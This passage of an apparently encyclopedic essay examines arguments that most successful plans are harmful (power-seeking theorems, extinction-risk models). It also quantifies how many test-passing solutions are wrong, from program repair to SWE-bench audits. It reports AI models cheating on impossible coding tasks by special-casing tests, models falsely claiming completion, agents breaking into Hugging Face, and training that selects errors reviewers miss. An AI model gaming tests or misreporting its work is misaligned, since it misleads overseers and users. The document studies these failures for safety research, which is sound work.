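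Even a plan that involves gathering resources can succeed without killing everyone. If a project needs a large laboratory for ten years, taking over the world's farmland would add little to its chance of success. MIRI's conclusion holds only if most successful plans involve either taking resources long after more have stopped helping, or removing people because they are a threat.

### Plans that contain a planner

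A related argument from 2022 concerns an AI system that only gives advice and honestly answers a user's request for a plan to cure cancer. According to the argument, if all possible plans were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would rely on *consequentialism* (choosing actions for their expected results) and on acquiring power, which helps with most tasks. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. The difficulty comes from searching for a plan that works, so it remains even if the system can't act.

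A plan for a hard task may need to include a person, a team or a program that looks at each result and decides what to do next, because nobody can write out every step in advance. A research project with 50 experiments and two possible results for each has about a quadrillion possible sequences of results, and no document can list a response to every one. Someone who approves the plan is also approving all the decisions that this decision-maker will make later.

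If harmful plans outnumber good ones by enough, even a very careful reader will accept mostly harmful ones. Suppose the reader wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million. With 100 harmful plans for every good one, the reader accepts 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. With 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, the reader accepts 10^44 harmful plans for each good one. Nine independent checks of this accuracy would restore the ratio of 10,000 good plans to one harmful one, but checks with the same blind spots would achieve far less.

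Machine learning could find rare good plans faster than random search. If one plan in 100 million is good and evaluating a plan takes ten hours, finding a good one by random draws would take more than 100,000 years of work. But people can also judge which of two bad plans is better, and a search could use those judgements to move towards good plans step by step. Researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by having people compare its attempts long before any of them was a proper backflip. However, such a search moves towards whatever the reviewers prefer, and if it continues long enough, it may end at the equivalent of a marketing world.

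### How both claims can be true

The two claims rely on different acceptance tests and different base distributions.

| | A random acceptable world | A random successful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Possible futures, or those that a few realistic decisions lead to | All plans that anyone could write, weighted by length |
| Acceptance test | Inspectors approve of the result | The plan achieves a technological goal |
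| Claimed bad share | Low | Close to 100% |

A future in which everyone has died would fail the first test, because the inspectors would notice, but it could pass the second, which requires only that the technology exist at the end.

Suppose that among the plans that achieve some goal, there are 1,000 harmful ones for every harmless one. About 99.9% of the plans are then harmful, as MIRI would expect. Suppose also that inspectors approve every harmless plan and wrongly approve one in 100,000 harmful plans. Only about 1% of the approved plans are harmful, so a random approved plan is probably harmless even though most plans that achieve the goal are harmful. But if the inspectors wrongly approve one in 1,000 harmful plans, the harmful share of approved plans rises to 50%, and if they wrongly approve one in 100, it rises to about 91%.

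The risk therefore depends on whether harmful plans outnumber harmless ones by more than the inspectors can filter out. The rarity of siren worlds is reassuring only if good worlds are much more common. As a task gets harder, good plans may become scarcer, and finding one then takes a wider search, which is more likely to turn up a deceptive plan. In the earlier figures, one world in 10^100 was good and one in 10^120 was deceptive. If only one in 10^118 were good, a search of 10^119 worlds would almost certainly find a good one, but would also have about a 10% chance of finding a deceptive one.

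### Counting goals instead of plans

The closest thing to a mathematical version of these arguments works by counting goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) begins with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three possible endings. Pac-Man can let a nearby ghost kill him, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the player in some order, with each order representing a different goal. Being killed has the highest value in only two of the six possible orders, so a player who always picks the best ending escapes in the other four.

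The player doesn't have to be good at maximising. The table applies several decision rules to this example.

| How the player chooses | Chance of escape if the ghost ranks first | If it ranks second | If it ranks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ending | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Worst ending | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Better of two random endings | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Random ending worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
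| Any ending at random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Every average is two-thirds because two of the three endings involve escaping, and these rules distinguish the ghost only by its value. Searching less hard therefore doesn't change the average.

The general theorem concerns *retargetable* decision-makers, whose choices change when their goal changes. Suppose that whenever a goal leads to an outcome in set A, n different rearrangements of its values lead to an outcome in set B instead, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same goal. Then, among all rearrangements of a goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, A contains the ghost, B contains the two fruits, and n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this kind of tendency holds for maximising, best-of-n, satisficing (picking at random among outcomes above a threshold) and quantilisers with a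 uniform base distribution.

Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency power-seeking because a player who is still alive can reach more outcomes than a dead one. They expect it to strengthen as training methods improve. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where rewards are hard to find, an older learning algorithm never leaves the first room, whatever its reward. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to pursue many more outcomes, most of which require leaving that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable systems will seek power over people for similar reasons.

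The theorem doesn't directly support MIRI's claim, because it concerns the share of goals that favour keeping options open, not the share of harmful plans among those that achieve one particular goal, such as brain emulation. Keeping options open can also be harmless, as when Pac-Man avoids a ghost.

The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes, as it does in counting arguments about trained networks. If death by each of four differently coloured ghosts counted as a separate outcome, there would be four deaths and two fruits, and two-thirds of the rearranged goals would favour dying. Developers also choose goals deliberately rather than by shuffling values at random. A developer who wants the apple gives it the highest value, regardless of how many other goals would have led elsewhere.

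Turner and Tadepalli state several limits. Their results don't prove that people will build misaligned systems that seek power. The conclusion is less worrying if a system shares people's aims, and it doesn't follow if the system's decisions aren't retargetable. They also cite a separate essay in which Turner argues that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise it. Reward changes a network's behaviour during training, but the network may generalise in some other way. In that case, counting reward functions is less useful for predicting the system's goals after training.

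An online reader objected that an earlier paper in this line of work addresses only self-preservation, and that a statement about acquiring resources was changed from a theorem to a conjecture between one draft and the next. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems meant to formalise the case for power-seeking AI face five challenges.

### Real planners do not draw at random

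Critics object to arguments that infer what AI systems' plans will be like from what most possible plans are like. They point out that almost any random string of code crashes and almost any random string of letters is gibberish, yet people write programs that work and books that make sense.

Defenders reply that programmers get working software by running faulty versions and fixing them, whereas a sufficiently powerful AI system might leave nobody able to fix it after its first serious failure. The critics expect early systems to be too weak to do that much damage, which would give developers time to learn from their mistakes. They also point out that engineers have built bridges, aircraft and tunnels with comparatively few disasters. The defenders doubt that lessons from weak systems will apply to the first dangerous one. MIRI adds that software able to withstand attack has nearly always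 lagged far behind software that merely works. But it accepts that people can succeed at projects in which many things have to go right, such as NASA's rocket launches.

In a footnote, MIRI concedes that a random plan isn't a particularly good approximation of what machine learning systems produce. It argues that people trust plans because the ones they know are weak or come from human minds, which share many values and ways of thinking. AI systems lack that shared background, and their plans won't always be weak. This more modest argument depends on the system that generates the plans rather than on a count of all possible plans. As one critic observed, we can describe any process that produces plans as random sampling from some distribution. To predict disaster, someone has to show that an AI system's own distribution gives most of its probability to harmful plans.

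#### Chess and other narrow tasks

Another critic tested the cancer argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess engines beat every human player without seizing resources or harming anyone. If the argument works for curing cancer, it must rely on some property of that task and not on its form alone.

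The share of harmful plans may depend on how closely the task is connected to the rest of the world. A chess engine chooses only among legal moves, none of which can hurt anybody. A chess-playing system that could also act outside the game might drug its opponent to win, or take over other computers to calculate more deeply. The number of possible plans may matter too. With enough computing power, a program could safely try every arrangement of 100 atoms to find one that works as a simple logic circuit. A search through much larger arrangements might find one that contains a computer running a dangerous AI system.

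The critic accepted that a highly capable system with broad aims could be dangerous even when its task is chess. The practical question is how dangerous the first system able to do a useful task will be. That system might be much better at science than at gaining power, just as people became good at building civilisations long before they were good at advanced mathematics. Defenders of the cancer argument expect that any system able to do a sufficiently difficult task could also work out how to act against its developers. Nobody in the discussion could say how difficult the task would have to be.

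#### Learning from human examples

Large language models learn from human-written text, so they start with a strong bias towards human ways of doing things. Their base distribution is therefore very different from one that weights all plans by length. Some critics also argue that networks trained on human language develop internal representations much like those in human brains. If so, their plans for ambitious projects might mostly resemble human ones, including the restraint people ordinarily show.

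MIRI replies that a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model need not resemble a cloud. The system that best predicts human text might work very differently from a human mind. But this reply is about how the system works internally, while the bad share depends on the plans it produces. A user can ask how a human expert would approach a task, and plans that imitate human experts are a very different set from all plans that would work.

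Training on human text is less reassuring if nobody has ever done the task, because there is no successful human plan to imitate. It is also less reassuring when reinforcement learning follows, since rewards can make rare behaviour common. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that training on human text doesn't rule out harmful ways of pursuing a narrow goal, but we can't estimate from one case how common they are.

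### What a model would need to test the claim

The answers in the Pac-Man example and the invented calculations above follow from a few assumed numbers. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine what a model would have to include to be informative about a similar claim, that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They call this claim the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true.

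They explain their method with a dispute about a rocket. Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is aimed at the Moon's present position, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the dispute, however precise it is in other ways. A useful model need not be accurate in every detail, but it has to include whatever the argument depends on.

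The argument they examine runs as follows. People can't specify their values perfectly. A wrongly specified goal gives a system reasons to use or dismantle parts of its environment, and people depend on that environment to survive. A sufficiently powerful system can get around restrictions on its actions. For a model to test this argument, Kovarik and colleagues require it to meet at least these conditions:

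- Its designers tried to represent the real problem reasonably accurately.
- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" aren't basic building blocks. A model in which the system chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm" fails this condition.
- The system can change or dismantle almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The system has at least one realistic way around restrictions. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or use effects that its designers didn't know about.

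Pac-Man fails several of these conditions because the character can't dismantle the maze and no ending represents human extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of competition for resources fails the condition about basic concepts because it represents well-being as a simple quantity. Such models can still show that part of an argument is coherent, but not that the whole argument applies to the real world.

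A mathematical proof would also require experts to work out the best strategies in the model and show that they are close to optimal. Kovarik and colleagues note that this is possible in toy problems and some forms of poker, but not in the real world or a faithful simulation of it. Each of the other conditions seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets all of them may be too complex for a proof. Experiments avoid that problem, but informative ones may require building the kind of powerful system that might be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods could fail to detect the risk even if it is real.

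Their claim also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. For approximate optimisers, it would be more useful to estimate how much optimisation makes harm likely, and how that amount depends on the goal. Kovarik and colleagues leave this quantitative question aside, but they suggest that researchers may be able to split the larger problem into parts that they can study with manageable models. For instance, a model that doesn't represent people could be used to test how much gathering extra resources improves a plan's chance of success.

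## Measured shares of wrong answers among those that pass checks

Researchers can count the wrong solutions among computer programs that passed their tests, though nobody can list every plan that would cure cancer and count the harmful ones. They collect the programs, test them further or read them, and record how many are wrong. The wrong share has ranged from about a tenth to well over 90%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how often the generator is right and how often a wrong solution passes.

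### From a false-pass rate to a bad share

Suppose a system writes 10,000 solutions, of which 100 are correct. A check accepts all the correct ones and 5% of the 9,900 wrong ones. Of the 595 solutions it accepts, 495 (83%) are wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Let p be the fraction of candidates that are correct, and let f be the false-pass rate, the probability that a wrong solution passes. If every correct solution passes, then

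bad share = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p)

The bad share is the share of all candidates that are wrong and pass, divided by the share that pass. The table gives it for several values of both shares.

| False-pass rate (f) | 1% of candidates correct | 10% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 82% | 33% | 5% |
| 5% | 83% | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

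A weak check on a good generator can leave a smaller share of wrong answers than a strong check on a poor one. To keep the bad share at 5%, a check can pass one wrong solution in 19 if half the candidates are correct, but only about one in 1,900 if 1% are. In the base-conversion example, wrong programs passed the five tests at similar rates, 13% for generator X and 18% for generator Y. The bad shares were 10% and 90% because X was right 54% of the time and Y only 2%.

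A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example with 10,000 solutions, a second check that independently passes 5% of wrong solutions would let through about 25 of the 495 that passed the first, and the share of wrong solutions would fall from 83% to 20%. If the second check tends to make the same errors as the first and passes half of those 495, about 248 remain and the share is still 71%.

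Real second checks on repaired programs have been closer to the weaker case. Wu and colleagues describe a filter based on the assumption that a good repair changes the runs that used to fail more than the runs that used to pass. It rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones, which cut the bad share from 79% to 62%. A stronger method compares each patch with the developer's own repair on randomly generated inputs. It rejected 274 of 381 wrong patches in another collection, which cut the bad share from 60% to 31%. However, this method requires a developer's repair, which someone who still needs a repair doesn't have.

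The false-pass rate depends on the candidates as well as the check. It is higher when the candidates contain many choices that no test covers, and training on approval can raise it by favouring errors that the reviewer accepts. A rate measured on one generator's mistakes can therefore be wrong for another's. Wu and colleagues report that researchers tried nine existing methods for spotting wrong patches on a new collection of patches, and the methods based on similarity or machine learning became less accurate.

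### Counts from program repair

The fullest counts come from automated program repair. The developers of GenProg, one of the best-known early repair tools, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 faults in large programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 faults, no reported patch produced the right outputs even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error, not what it printed. Of the 18 faults with a patch that did pass the tests, only two had a correct patch.

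The bad share is similar if we count patches instead of faults. The table also includes two other tools from the same study and PraPR, whose figures come from Wu and colleagues.

| Tool | Patches that passed | Correct | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 89% |
| PraPR | 1,988 | 83 | 96% |

Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of part of the program. Removing the code where a program crashes stops the crash, and the other tests still pass if none of them depends on what that code did. Some of these patches removed features that people wanted, and others opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 faults and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the three tools they had examined.

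They also strengthened the tests by adding one that exposed each wrong patch. When they reran GenProg on the same faults, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that its search space contained no correct patch for these faults, in which case better tests could only remove wrong answers. For a user, no patch is still better than one that quietly deletes a security check. Similarly, Wu and colleagues report that a test for crashes and memory errors rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but that building it into another repair tool led to only one more correct repair.

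Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how rare correct patches were in the search spaces themselves. They left out 36 of the 105 faults, which turned out to be deliberate changes to the software. For each of the other 69, they examined 16 search spaces for two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, or 1,104 spaces in total. For 45 faults, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the remaining 24, no space contained more than one, and the largest number for any fault was four.

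Wrong patches that passed the tests usually outnumbered correct ones by a factor of hundreds or more. The exception was the interpreter for the programming language PHP, where the factor was typically in the tens. It had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the study. For three of the PHP faults, every passing patch that the tools found was correct.

Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more faults, but the tools then returned fewer correct patches. Prophet's standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 faults, and the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of them. Its largest space contained a correct patch for 24 faults, but the first patch to pass was correct for only six. For 11 of the others, a wrong patch passed first, and for the remaining seven, Prophet found no patch that passed within the 12-hour limit.

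Long and Rinard's results also show how much search order matters. Outside PHP, Prophet's standard search space yielded 2,564 passing patches within the time limit, of which seven were correct, so a random choice among them would be wrong 99.7% of the time. But Prophet ranks candidates by their resemblance to repairs people have made, and the first passing patch was correct for five of the nine faults where any patch passed. The ranking cut the chance of a wrong result to 44% with the same tests.

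These counts depend on who decides what is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches, but not on the other 71.

### Passing patches from language models

Language models' patches are better than random edits, so a smaller share of those that pass the tests are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. A system receives a description of the issue and a copy of the project, and returns a patch. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue.

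One task concerned SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with a false error about imaginary coordinates. A coding tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever automatic evaluation was off. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected.

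Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked 877 passing patches from three tools. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just the test files the benchmark uses, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then used a language model to look for tests on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%). Different behaviour is not always wrong, so they examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51, often apparently because the task was not specified precisely enough.

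From these figures, they estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. Neither figure includes errors that no test revealed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger audit, found a higher share. It covered 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on the benchmark at the end of 2025. A language model wrote tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the systems' patches, or 20%. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

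Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Every category was a type of error, with none for a correct patch, so this sample doesn't show how many rejections were unfair. Excluding all the tasks where they found an unfair new test lowers the share of rejected patches to 15%.

The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so about 21% of its passing patches were wrong if the new tests are right. In that case, 37.8% of all its patches were wrong, and 16.6 percentage points of those had passed, so the original tests passed about 44% of its wrong patches. The share of wrong patches among those that passed was moderate only because the system was usually right. If the tests passed the same fraction of wrong patches from a system that was right 1% of the time, 98% of its passing patches would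 be wrong.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the audit on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best system scored 45.9%. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 15 on SWE-bench Verified.

The share of unacceptable patches is higher still if V is the standard of the software's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches as they would review real contributions. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concludes that maintainers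 would not adopt about half of the models' passing patches.

Some of the rejected patches solved the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the fault or broke something else, so the result doesn't show that half of the patches were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

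Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language have no test suite, so f is the chance that a reader accepts a false proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists compelling but false proofs among the errors that leading models make, citing Feldman and Karbasi (2025). Suppose one in ten proofs of a difficult statement is right, and an expert accepts every correct proof and one false proof in five. Then about 64% of the accepted proofs are false. Computer-checked proofs avoid most of this risk because a sound proof checker has a false-pass rate close to zero, but people still have to make sure that the proof is of the statement they care about.

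### Trying again until something passes

A system that can retry after a failed test will pass more often, but each retry also gives a wrong solution another chance to pass. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, and 10% of its wrong solutions pass. If it tries until something passes, the accepted solution is correct 71% of the time, and allowing more attempts does not raise that figure. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt would be more reliable, even without a test.

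More attempts can also make the results worse when some tasks are beyond the model. For example, a model might be right on half of its attempts at 50 tasks and never right on another 50, with 10% of wrong solutions passing the checks. The table shows the scores for these 100 tasks, with one point for each correct accepted solution, minus one for each wrong one, and zero for each task on which nothing passes.

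| Attempts allowed per task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Bad share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 | 23% | 18 |
| 3 | 41 | 18 | 30% | 24 |
| 10 | 45 | 37 | 45% | 8 |
| 30 | 45 | 52 | 54% | −7 |

After a few attempts, the model has solved nearly all the tasks it can solve. Further attempts mostly turn unanswered tasks into wrong answers. The best number of attempts here is three. If wrong solutions did more harm, the best number would be lower, and above a certain level of harm the model should not try again at all. For any single task, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong stays the same with more attempts, but the overall share rises because more of the accepted solutions come from tasks the model cannot do.

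Revising work after seeing test results involves a similar trade-off. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 coding tasks, checked them against tests generated by a program, and then revised them. Separate tests, which the models hadn't seen, measured whether the patches worked.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the separate tests |
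|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision added 22 passing patches for each model, but only eight more working patches for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nine for GPT-4o. More than half of the net gain in passes therefore came from patches that didn't work. These models are old, and the figures apply to one way of revising patches.

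### Tasks with no correct solution

If a task has no correct solution, p is zero and every pass is a false one. The formula therefore gives a bad share of 100% for any false-pass rate above zero, and the pass rate measures how often a system finds a wrong solution that the check accepts.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses this idea to measure cheating. It takes ordinary coding tasks and changes a test to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The system is told to follow the instructions if the two conflict, so it can pass only by violating them, such as by treating 7 as a special case. An honest system therefore scores 0%. One set of tasks consists of short algorithmic problems, and another of realistic changes to software with many files.

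The published overview gives cheating rates for five models, which Kellogg (2025) names. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%.

Newer models still do this. According to Bowkis and colleagues, who cite the developers' reports, Claude Opus 4.7 by default attempts to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't form a trend with those from 2025, because an attempt to cheat may fail and a false claim of success may not involve a passing test.

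They also don't measure how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution is usually available. Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. The formula also implies that cheats make up a larger share of passes on harder tasks, even if a system's tendency to cheat when stuck stays the same. Suppose a system passes by cheating in half of the cases where it can't find a real solution. Cheats are then 5% of its passes if it can solve 90% of its tasks, and 82% if it can solve 10%.

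Cheating also makes it harder to say how capable a system is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that unintended solutions can stop an evaluation from measuring what its designers think it measures. It adds that they can make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the purpose of the instructions scores lower than one that exploits a loophole.

How much the score changes depends on how the evaluators treat attempts that involve cheating. Some evaluators summarise a system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The figures below are invented, for a system that cheats more as tasks get longer.

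| Length of task | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Pass rate if cheats count as successes | Pass rate if evaluators discard cheated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 12% | 62% | 57% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% | 50% | 29% |

The system's time horizon is two hours if cheats count as failures and eight hours if they count as successes. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives four hours, but this assumes that the system would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheats as failures, however, can understate what the system could do if it had no loophole to exploit. Evaluators who publish only one of these figures don't show that the result can change by a factor of four depending on how cheats are counted.

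### Tests that reject correct work

The formula assumes that every correct solution passes. If some fail, the denominator uses p multiplied by the fraction of correct solutions that pass, instead of p alone. In the example with 10,000 solutions, if the check rejects half of the correct ones and still passes 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 50 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones, and the bad share rises from 83% to 91%. A check that is too strict about irrelevant details can therefore reject correct solutions and raise the share of wrong ones among those it accepts.

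Tests that reject correct solutions are common in coding benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with at least six reviews by experienced engineers for each, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had such tests. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose these tasks because models had solved them inconsistently, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no such flaw, at least 16% of the 500 would be affected.

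The tests can reject correct patches for the same reason that they let wrong ones through. They come from pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and were written to confirm one particular change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that these tests can be too strict because they don't set a standard that works for any valid solution. For example, a test may require an exact error message that the task never mentions. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10% of the 300 tasks lacked information a solver would need, such as a required name or phrase.

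METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't contradict the audit, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers reviewed solutions that the tests had rejected, most of which may have been wrong.

Strengthening a test suite can create new errors of this kind. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks depended on details of the developers' fix, so they rewrote or removed them. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment that used generated tests to filter patches. About 48% of the patches that passed the filter were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter rejected four-fifths of the correct patches. In a larger comparison on 619 tasks, the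 best method produced tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. For only 9% of tasks, the tests also classified all the other sampled patches correctly, according to the benchmark's labels.

In the worst case, the tests reject every solution that follows the task's description, which accidentally makes the task impossible to solve as described. A system can pass only if it guesses the missing requirement, remembers the developers' fix from its training data, or finds a way around the tests. On such tasks, a higher score isn't evidence of better work, and training a system to raise its score would reward whichever of these it did.

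## Errors selected to pass review

Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of flawed drafts, and a system writes 100 flawed drafts of a report. If each draft independently has a 2% chance of passing review, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 2% is an average over flaws that arose without regard to whether the reviewer would catch them. It does not limit the miss rate for *selected errors*, which are errors that are present because they passed review. If the system submits flawed drafts until one passes, the draft that reaches the user always contains a flaw the reviewer missed.

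A second look by the same reviewer may not help. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of flaw, and the reviewer always recognises 98 and never recognises the other two. The reviewer misses only 2% of random flaws, but any flaw that got through is one the reviewer can't recognise, so a second look won't find it.

### What training on approval leaves behind

Training on a reviewer's approval selects for errors the reviewer misses, even if nothing in the system aims to deceive. In the invented example below, the reviewer notices every visible flaw but no hidden ones. Training removes every kind of draft the reviewer rejects and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged.

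| | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts | 50% | 98% | 1% | 33% |
| Drafts with a visible flaw | 49% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Drafts with a hidden flaw | 1% | 2% | 2% | 67% |
| Reviewer's miss rate on flawed drafts | 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Training improves the work on both tasks. On the easy task, the share of flawed drafts falls from 50% to 2%. But the reviewer now approves every draft, so approval no longer helps to tell sound drafts from flawed ones. On the hard task, two-thirds of the approved drafts are flawed, even though the reviewer, if tested on drafts from before training, would still miss only 2% of the flawed ones.

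Random mistakes by the reviewer do much less damage. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the errors are random and the correct label is still the most common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers in reinforcement learning, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often the checker errs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas errors the system can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse.

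The synthesis also describes a checker that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the generator was stronger. Almost all the error rates in the synthesis come from fixed collections of answers, so they may understate how often a system in training produces errors it can exploit. But *Checking the Checkers* notes that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

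*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that three AI models could readily recognise wrong solutions that had passed a weak set of tests when those solutions came from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two leading models did only slightly better than chance on the kind of wrong solutions they produced themselves. The best-performing model did somewhat better, but still far worse than on the small model's mistakes. The paper presents this as a reason for further research rather than a result, because it concerns only two models and one set-up.

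### Safety research that passes review

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to a plan for making advanced AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. Each generation helps produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them.

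They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even without deliberate sabotage. Much of the research consists of what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to test it in safer settings, or test weaker systems, and judge what the results imply. Even tasks that look clear-cut contain such judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

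AI agents trained on human approval are under more pressure to produce research that looks right than human researchers usually are, so their remaining mistakes should be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Bowkis and colleagues expect other features of AI research to make its errors harder to spot. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not think to look for them even when they are easy to correct. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and future safety arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. If agents also start to design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

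Science often recovers from mistakes that reviewers miss. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but gave up the idea after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on such correction, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

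Most of this is argument rather than measurement. They don't compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in equivalent human research. Their figures for cheating and false claims by current models come from impossible coding tasks and cover only errors that developers noticed, so the figures don't measure how common unnoticed errors are. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, so the argument depends on AI training applying more pressure to win approval than human researchers face. This is plausible when training rewards approval over a huge number of attempts, but how much more pressure it applies is unknown.

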